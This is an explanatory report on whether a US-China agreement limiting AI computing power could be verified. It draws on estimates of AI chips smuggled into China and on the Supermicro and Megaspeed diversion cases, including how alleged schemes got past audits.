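# Sanctions evasion as evidence on whether rival states could verify limits on AI computing power

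## What a compute agreement would have to check, and how evasion is measured

A compute agreement is a deal between states to limit, register or monitor the chips that train and run advanced AI systems, and the uses to which their owners put them. "Compute" means the computing power that these chips supply, mostly from data centres. The two states that matter most for such a deal, the United States and China, are rivals, and each would want to check that the other was keeping its word. Nobody has yet tried this with AI chips. But governments have spent decades trying to stop other states from trading in particular goods, including missile electronics, oil, centrifuge parts and, since 2022, AI chips. Buyers and sellers have evaded those bans, and investigators have measured some of the evasion. Their figures are the nearest thing negotiators have to a track record.

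An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of listed goods to certain countries or users, or requires a license for it. Much of the evasion works through front companies, which are firms that buy goods on behalf of a hidden, forbidden user. The sale looks lawful, and the goods are diverted, or transferred to the forbidden user, afterwards.

As of early December 2026, no compute agreement existed. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that at a Washington summit in September the American and Chinese governments agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed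 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its curbs on China's access to advanced chips.

### Why chips

An AI developer needs algorithms, data and chips. A treaty could in principle limit any of these, but an employee can carry out an algorithm on a memory stick, and nobody can count the copies. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that draw a lot of power, and training (adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well) takes large numbers of them at once.

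Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that limits on AI compute could be verified because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. They estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. The field also uses the H100 as its standard unit of compute. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one H100, which the research group Epoch AI measures by the number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can do per second.

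Few firms can make chips of this class. Nvidia designs the largest share, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading designs sold outside China, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print their finest features. If a handful of companies cooperated, a government could count new chips as they left the factory, which it could never do with code.

This advantage may not last. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they could buy under US licences, as China tried to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. A chip made in a Chinese factory need not pass through TSMC or American customs. Scher and colleagues similarly expect that the longer a deal is delayed, the more likely it is that supply-chain bottlenecks will loosen and hardware will spread more widely,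 which they think could make robust verification impossible.

### What an agreement might contain

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent that. It is far stricter than anything the two governments have publicly discussed, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it is missing. It is still a good example because it is specific and a milder deal would probably borrow some of its parts.

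The first part is a limit on training, which Scher and colleagues state in FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals, and the total FLOP of a training run is the amount of arithmetic that went into the model. (FLOP per second, a confusingly similar term, is the speed of a chip.) Under the draft:

- nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP;
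- a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs the coalition's approval and takes place under its monitoring;
- a run below 10²² FLOP needs neither.

These ceilings are low enough that the ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025. By the paper's figures, they took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, respectively.

The second part would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility, so the owner of any larger cluster would in effect have to register it. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from production onwards so that none went unmonitored. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant mechanisms to do part of the monitoring. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some kinds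 of research, because better algorithms could make AI more capable without larger training runs.

The chip limit gives decent protection to the upper training threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, but hardly any to the lower one, 10²² FLOP. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ dense 8-bit operations per second. If a training run achieves half of that, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, 16 H100s do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. An unregistered cluster of that size would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A thousand H100s, which cost about $31 million in 2025 prices, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. Sixty lawful clusters of 16 contain nearly as many chips, and could be used for the same purpose if their owners found a way to train one model across all of them.

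### Declared chips and undeclared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes two things that a party to a compute agreement would have to verify. The first is that the other side's declared uses of large-scale compute, meaning those it has reported, comply with the rules. This includes checking, for example, that a developer produced a model in the way it claims and that the model has the properties it is supposed to have. The second is that the other side has no undeclared uses. A state might run a secret job in a known data centre, or it might have data centres or large scattered collections of chips that nobody else knows about.

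Records of smuggling and sanctions-busting bear mainly on the last possibility, undeclared chips. They document how goods reached places where the controlling side did not want them, and how long that side took to find out. They contain very little about whether an inspector in a registered data centre could tell a forbidden training run from a permitted use of an existing model. That is an engineering problem, and the tools Baker and colleagues survey for it, such as security features in the chips and devices that tap the traffic between them, have no real counterpart in the record on oil tankers. The smuggling record also doesn't cover renting. The American curbs of November 2026 extend to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. In such cases the chip stays where its lawful owner put it, and only the user is forbidden.

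A state's covert stock is the compute it holds outside an agreement's monitoring at a given time. The state could build this stock by holding back chips it already owned when the agreement began. It could also divert new chips from the monitored supply, much as smugglers do now, or make chips in a factory the other side had not found. The closest precedents for a hidden chip factory are secret nuclear plants. Estimates of the banned chips already in China matter for the first method, because chips that arrived through front companies are missing from the exporters' sales records and would be among the easier ones to leave off a declaration.

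Whether states can verify a compute agreement depends heavily on which agreement it is, and the two papers have different violations in mind. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. At the speed assumed above, 5,000 H100s running for three months do about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some forty times the run that Scher and colleagues would ban outright. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would need as much power and cooling as a large industrial building. Seventeen H100s, one more than two eight-chip servers hold, would already break MIRI's rule.

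### Leakage and its denominators

People who write about evasion often report the percentage of a controlled good that "leaks". Three denominators are in common use, so the figure means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

In an invented example, the world makes a million AI chips in a year. Country B makes 70,000 of them, and a ban forbids all other producers from selling to it. Smugglers bring in 30,000, so B ends the year with 100,000 new chips. Economists estimate that B would have imported 200,000 without the ban.

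| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply share | Leaked goods as a share of all such goods produced or in existence | 30,000 of 1,000,000, or 3% |
| Recipient share | Leaked goods as a share of what the forbidden user has | 30,000 of 100,000, or 30% |
| Surviving trade share | Trade that continues under a ban as a share of the trade expected without it | 30,000 of 200,000, or 15% |

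A defender of the ban can truthfully say that 97% of the world's chips were not smuggled, while a critic can truthfully say that smugglers supplied nearly a third of B's chips. The recipient share (smuggled chips as a fraction of B's chips) equals the supply share (smuggled chips as a fraction of the world's chips) multiplied by the ratio of the world's chips to B's, which here is ten to one. Any estimate of the chips smuggled into China will therefore look larger as a share of China's own chips than as a share of world production.

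The recipient share can also change when the amount of smuggling doesn't. If B's factories all closed, the same 30,000 chips would make up 100% of its supply, though the ban would be no leakier. It is easy to apply a share to the wrong total. Someone who read that "30% leaked" and applied it to the world's million chips would get 300,000 smuggled chips, ten times too many.

The surviving trade share has a different weakness, which is that its denominator, the number of chips B would have bought without the ban, has to be estimated. If reasonable estimates run from 100,000 to 300,000 chips, the share runs from 30% down to 10%. The share is still the natural measure for a good like oil, where a ban aims to shrink a trade that was already large and well recorded.

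All of these calculations assume that the 30,000 figure is known, but in real cases it rarely is. The detected fraction is the share of all violations, by volume, that the monitoring side ever finds. If prosecutors in the example bring cases covering 6,000 chips, the detected fraction is 20%, and an observer who relied on court records alone would put the supply share at 0.6% instead of 3%. The accuracy of real leakage estimates therefore depends on the method used to estimate undetected violations.

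### Lags, and Nitze's test

Past cases can also be used to measure two delays. The detection lag is the time from the first violation until the monitoring side has proof of it. The response lag is the time from that proof until action stops the violation. Suppose B's smugglers bring in 2,500 chips a month, the other side has proof after 18 months, and it needs six more months to shut down the route. By then B has 60,000 smuggled chips, which it can keep using unless the response covers them as well.

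It is hard to date the moment when a violation is proven. A monitoring state relies on what the agreement lets its inspectors see and on its national technical means, which are its own ways of watching from outside, such as satellites and intercepted communications. These often give it grounds for suspicion well before it has evidence that would convince a third party, and a suspected state has a strong incentive to turn inspectors back before they find such evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can partly deal with this by presuming that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or by defining the refusal itself as a violation. Either rule would shorten the detection lag, since a refusal is much easier to prove than the existence of a hidden data centre.

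To decide how quickly violations must be detected, arms controllers usually use a test that Paul Nitze, who advised Ronald Reagan on arms control, set out in the debate over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Verification is effective if the other side would find any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. The test does not require catching every violation, so a few missiles could sit unnoticed in a barn for years without making the treaty a bad one, as long as they made no difference to the balance of forces.

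For compute, the benefit of cheating is mainly the trained model. A response after the training run has finished may be too late, because a state that loses its hidden chips can keep a copy of the model. The two lags together therefore have to be shorter than the time it takes to gather the chips and finish the run. In the invented case, if B used every smuggled chip from the day it arrived, it would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days and 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 months, shortly before the other side had its proof. Reaching 10²⁸ FLOP would take about four and a half years, so a response after two years would come well before then. With the same smuggling and the same lags, whether the agreement passes Nitze's test depends on what size of run counts as significant.

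There is no agreement on that size. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they set their thresholds low. They also expect developers to keep getting more from the same amount of training as algorithms and data improve. If they are right, a covert stock of chips too small to matter when the parties signed could become significant some years later, even if no chips were added.

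## How many banned AI chips reached China

The American controls on AI chips are the closest precedent for a compute agreement because they cover the same goods. But the controls are recent, and courts have yet to rule on most of the alleged smuggling. Any estimate of how many chips reached China therefore rests partly on unproven claims and partly on guesses about undetected smuggling.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

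In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, which Chinese firms had bought freely since 2020, and its successor, the H100. To keep selling to China, Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Chinese customers bought about 120,000 of each, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article by the analyst Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. In October 2023 Commerce blocked sales of these chips too, by setting much stricter limits on arithmetic performance.

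Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It had about 15% of the arithmetic performance of the H200, the best chip of that generation, but high memory bandwidth, which made it better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. According to ChinaTalk, China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to some 224,000 H100e, before the US Commerce Department required a licence for them in April 2025. The United States agreed to allow sales again in July. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the think tank IFP, reports that Chinese regulators then banned H20 imports, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

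In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. (An H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so it counts as about one H100e.) Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, remained banned. Under the 2026 terms, exporters must send each H200 through a testing laboratory in the United States, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could purchase just under a million H200s under this policy. But Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026.

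Until late 2023, Chinese firms could lawfully buy chips nearly as good as the banned ones and had little reason to smuggle. ChinaTalk therefore assumes that smuggled chips began to accumulate in significant numbers in 2024. The H20 restriction gave buyers another reason to turn to smuggled chips. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025.

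### Estimating from the export side

The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It counts only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One estimate starts from diversion, when chips leave the lawful supply chain outside China, and the other starts from resale inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, producing a distribution of possible answers.

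Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to compile twelve alleged cases of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000 H100e), and the other chips that auditors could not find at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (111,000 H100e). The other ten range from six A100s, attributed to a college student, to 10,000 H100s.

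Epoch AI then discounted these figures, since some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It assumed that between $1.25 billion and the full $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers in the indictment went to China. For Megaspeed, it allowed for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips. It also applied a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 80% and a 90% range of 61 to 94%.

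The last step, which has the least evidence behind it, scales up the result to include undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the diverted compute. The main text of its report gives a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10 to 80%, but a note gives a median of 24.5% and a range of 10 to 60%. The note probably describes the simulation's actual input, because its figures fit a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which Epoch AI used for other inputs. The median of a lognormal distribution with that range would be the square root of 10 times 60, or 24.5%.

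The figure of a quarter is an estimate influenced by data on other crimes, not a measurement of chip smuggling. Epoch AI says it drew on evidence about tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33% is. It argues that detection should be higher for chips than for some other illicit goods because a smuggler who is caught once leaves records of earlier shipments. That is a good reason to expect a higher detected fraction than for drugs, for example, but it doesn't establish whether the right number is 25% or 50%. Tax agencies can audit a random sample of returns to learn what their ordinary checks miss, but nobody has done the equivalent for companies that buy AI chips.

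Epoch AI's published median for diversion is about 530,000 H100e. Dividing the alleged total of 282,000 by 0.25 gives 1.13 million, over twice that median, because it scales up the allegations before discounting them. Taking the middle of each discounted range, Supermicro contributes about 106,000 H100e instead of 141,000, and Megaspeed about 55,000 instead of 111,000. Adding the small cases makes roughly 190,000. The 80% accuracy factor lowers this to about 153,000, and dividing by 0.25 gives 610,000. The remaining gap presumably comes from the shapes of the distributions, because multiplying and dividing middle values does not always give the median of the result.

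It is also possible to work backwards. A median of 530,000 with a detected fraction of 24.5% corresponds to about 130,000 H100e that investigators have found and that really arrived. Holding that number fixed shows how much depends on the assumption about detection:

| Assumed detected fraction | Implied total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
| 24.5% | 530,000 H100e |
| 60% | 220,000 H100e |
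| 80% | 160,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the diversion side is 180,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mostly because of uncertainty about this one input, which Epoch AI acknowledges cannot be resolved with the available evidence.

### Estimating from the Chinese market

Estimates based on resale multiply the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, so they don't require knowing what fraction of smuggling is detected. Reselling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

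Epoch AI estimated from such reports that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024. It widened the range to 20 to 200 for 2025 because fewer journalists had reported on the number of sellers. It assumed that each vendor handles 204 to 12,000 chips a year, but allowed for larger volumes during the months of the H20 restriction, when one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It also assumed that about 82% of chips pass through a broker, and scaled up the total to include the rest.

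With vendor sales ranging from 204 to 12,000 chips a year, a few big sellers could strongly affect the total. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, the median vendor sells about 1,600 chips a year, but the average is about 2,700. For 75 vendors, multiplying by the median gives a total of 118,000 chips a year, while using the average gives about 200,000. Nobody has audited any of these vendors' sales. The median estimate for resale is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

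Epoch AI combined the two sides by averaging their simulated draws, with more weight on diversion because it has firmer case-level evidence. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because each side has a long upper tail. Suppose, for simplicity, that each side had a two-thirds chance of being 400,000 and a one-third chance of being 1.6 million. The median of each would be 400,000. But the average of two independent draws would be 400,000 only when both were low, which happens four times in nine, so the median of the averages would be 1 million.

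Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one set of evidence is often paired with a low draw from the other. That is justified to the extent that the errors in the two sets are independent. The evidence overlaps somewhat, since five small cases appear in both sets and the servers that the *Financial Times* reported on sale in 2025 may include some from the Supermicro case. A compromise between 530,000 and 700,000, with more weight on the first, would be nearer 600,000 than 660,000. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty, but it is a reason not to read much into the exact figure of 660,000.

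### The other estimates

Two earlier estimates are of the same order of magnitude. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of around 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, order large volumes from server builders or chipmakers, and send some of the chips on to China. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' stated stock levels implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that these data are probably unreliable.

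ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100 equivalents. The 2025 median had been 240,000 before the Supermicro charges became public, while Zakaria was still working on the estimate. That one indictment raised the median by 30%.

Epoch AI set the three estimates side by side in H100e:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
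| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The table lists the CNAS median as 103,000 H100e because Epoch AI reads CNAS as assuming that about a third of the smuggled chips were older A100s. ChinaTalk used 140,000 because it counted them all as H100s. Different assumptions about the mix of chips also explain much of the gap between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI for 2025. Epoch AI assumed that about half of that year's smuggled chips were Blackwells, and one B200 is worth about 2.5 H100e.

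The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's estimate, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for vendors and volumes. All three rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations, so an error in those would affect every row.

Customs records offer a more independent check because they don't depend on how many smugglers have been caught. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a later analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If smuggled servers explain $3 billion of the gap, they held between 120,000 and 200,000 H100e at the manufacturers' prices in Epoch AI's list of cases. Mismatches between two countries' trade statistics can have innocent causes,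 such as goods that only passed through Malaysia. The estimate also leaves out any chips smuggled by other routes.

### A small share of the world's chips, a large share of China's

Epoch AI's median estimate of the banned compute that reached China is about 3% of all the AI compute in existence at the end of 2025, which was roughly 20 million H100 equivalents. That would be about a third of China's total compute, and about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

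Smuggled chips are part of China's total compute, so uncertainty about smuggling affects both the numerator and the denominator of the smuggled share. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through lawful purchases and domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up about 19% of China's compute at the bottom of the 90% interval for smuggled compute and 57% at the top.

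Other published estimates measure smuggled chips against different totals. CNAS's median estimate was that they made up 10% of the training capacity and 6% of the capacity for running models that China acquired in 2024 alone. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e is about a quarter of the compute it places inside China, or 16% if the total also includes the roughly one million H100e it thinks Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, argued in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The equivalent share in ChinaTalk's estimates is 52%.

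### How low or high the total could be

The best argument for a lower total is that the two large cases may be overstated. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors say that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. That is a fifth of the $2.5 billion that Epoch AI lists, though prosecutors also allege that most of the servers went to China. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the missing chips. Grunewald points out that Nvidia has not said how many it found there, and two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

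A total of 200,000 or 300,000 H100e is easier to defend than one of about 100,000. It requires doubts about Megaspeed and a fairly high detected fraction, but no rejection of the customs data. A sceptic could reach the lower total by accepting both points, counting only the $510 million and nothing for Megaspeed. That would leave about 60,000 of the 282,000 H100e, before any general reduction for bad reporting, and the total would be about 100,000 if investigators have found 60% of the smuggling. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. By Epoch AI's conversion, the chips in the *Financial Times* report alone were equivalent to about 44,000 H100e, sold in a single quarter, and the Malaysian trade gap alone suggests more than 100,000.

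However, Grunewald cites a newer allegation, reported by *The Information*, that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The claim comes from two people who know her, and it is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. If the claim is right, one network moved more chips than all twelve cases on Epoch AI's list combined. Even so, the true total would not necessarily be several times higher than Epoch AI estimated, because its simulation already allowed for large undiscovered schemes, and discovering one raises the fraction of smuggling detected as well as the number of chips known to be smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 was 466,000 chips, large enough to include a network of that size.

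None of these totals covers 2026. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, traces routes by which restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026, using Chinese government records, trade data and company filings. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

### What Nvidia's chief executive could say

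Nvidia should be better placed than any outside researcher to know how many banned chips reached China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that its most advanced chips were being smuggled there. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed they were, his first public admission, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

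Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang did not say how many chips had reached China. He said that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, and that it was learning about some of Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he also expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send its chips to China. That confidence is compatible with his statement about the supply chain only if the diversion happens after Nvidia's direct customers have resold the machines.

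Huang's closed House interview two days earlier had been no more informative. Two committee chairmen counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the transcript, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang left many questions unanswered when lawmakers queried Nvidia CEO* (2026). Huang may have been protecting his legal position, so these answers are poor evidence of what Nvidia's records contain.

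*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the number of diverted chips the most important thing the hearings were meant to establish, and says that Huang "could not, or would not" provide it. McGuire thinks investigators now need to go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold, but much of the alleged smuggling took place after the first sale, so counting chips as they left the factory would not have answered the senators' question.

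## How three large chip diversions came to light

Chip companies and the US government have several ways to check where AI chips end up. A seller can vet a customer before the sale, then visit the customer's site and count the machines. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, inspects some goods after delivery. A foundry, which makes chips that other firms design, can screen the orders it accepts. If the allegations are true, the Supermicro and Megaspeed schemes, the two largest on Epoch AI's list, got past vetting and site checks for more than a year. Another scheme got past order screening at TSMC, which made AI chips that ended up with Huawei.

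### Supermicro

Supermicro builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 17 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York filed a sealed indictment against three people connected with the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Two days later, they unsealed the indictment and the authorities arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang remained a fugitive.

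In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that the three men had a firm in Southeast Asia, identified only as Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped the servers through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics company repack them and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025.

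Company-1's purchases started small. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, cites the indictment as saying that Company-1 was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue. By the end of that fiscal year, in June 2024, Company-1 had made at most about 4% of the eventual $2.5 billion in purchases.

The first known warning came from inside Supermicro. As the orders grew, its compliance team put shipments on hold and, in late 2024, began an audit. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang tried to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases. Epoch AI also mentions, without giving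 a date, that BIS itself imposed a hold long before the indictment. If that is right, the government already had suspicions about Company-1 by then.

The holds did not stop the trade. In January 2025 the US government announced new AI export restrictions due to start in May, and Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May. That is $170 million a week over about three weeks, some seven times the average rate for 2024 and 2025. If the start date of a compute agreement were announced in advance, anyone planning to cheat would have the same reason to hurry.

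A stricter company audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled Company-1's rented warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Supermicro's compliance employee was allegedly elsewhere at the time, at entertainment paid for by Company-1. In December 2025 BIS sent its own officer, and Sun and a broker allegedly prepared the replicas again, with matching serial numbers.

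Both inspections were designed to confirm that correctly labeled boxes were in the right building. Replicas can pass that test, but they would fail if the inspector tried to switch them on. The inspectors could also have asked where Company-1 planned to plug the servers in. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers contained roughly 80,000 chips. At Nvidia's rated power for complete servers, roughly 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, they would draw more than 100 megawatts, and a grid connection of that size is much harder to forge than a lease. Prosecutors say that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers.

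The Justice Department's announcement does not explain what first led investigators to the scheme. The evidence it describes is mostly the defendants' messages on encrypted apps and surveillance footage of Sun and the broker working on the replicas. Neither the messages nor the footage came from the inspection procedure.

Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and circumvented its controls. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) called the company a victim of schemes that had deceived federal authorities as well as its own compliance team. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. But Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy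 to break export controls. The core of the case no longer rests on allegation alone, though the plea doesn't establish how much of the $2.5 billion reached China or what Liaw knew.

In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to hide illegal exports of AI servers to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

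Vetting sometimes works. In a separate case, prosecutors allege that three men used sham buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. One company's compliance controls stopped that order, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The refusal kept the chips out of China, but the authorities did not take the men into custody until March 2026, which gave them 29 months after the first order to try elsewhere.

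### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to the technology news site Tom's Hardware, the company began in 2023 after 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm, set up an offshore entity in Singapore with financial backing from the Chinese government.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, according to McGuire, who draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, a holding entity owned by Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly registered Singaporean company. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, then signed up as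 its main customer, and financiers put up billions of dollars. Suppliers could ship chips to Megaspeed without a licence because it was, on paper, a Singaporean company.

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, about 140 times its assets at the end of 2023. A bank would want to know who was behind such a customer, but the export rules looked at where the company had its headquarters, and Megaspeed's location was acceptable.

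In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list. Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers, which the list did not bind. McGuire suggests that one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US trade blacklist. Chip sellers can supply Aivres without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

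The stock count came closer to working. Megaspeed had imported hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of 50,000, or 37% of the imports, gave investigators a discrepancy to explain, but the count came two years after Megaspeed started buying. The gap also does not prove that any chips went to China. Some could have been in transit or in a warehouse, and Nvidia says it has since found nearly all of the missing chips. An auditor could settle whether any were diverted only by matching every serial number in the import records to a working machine.

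Journalists did much to expose Megaspeed. *The New York Times* published an investigation in October 2025. Two months later, Bloomberg compared the company's imports with its declared data centre capacity, and Tom's Hardware reported that American and Singaporean officials were examining whether chips were reaching China through it. Megaspeed's data centre landlord later removed it as a tenant. In a statement carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, Megaspeed rejected the allegations and said it followed all applicable rules, including US export controls. Nvidia reportedly said that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

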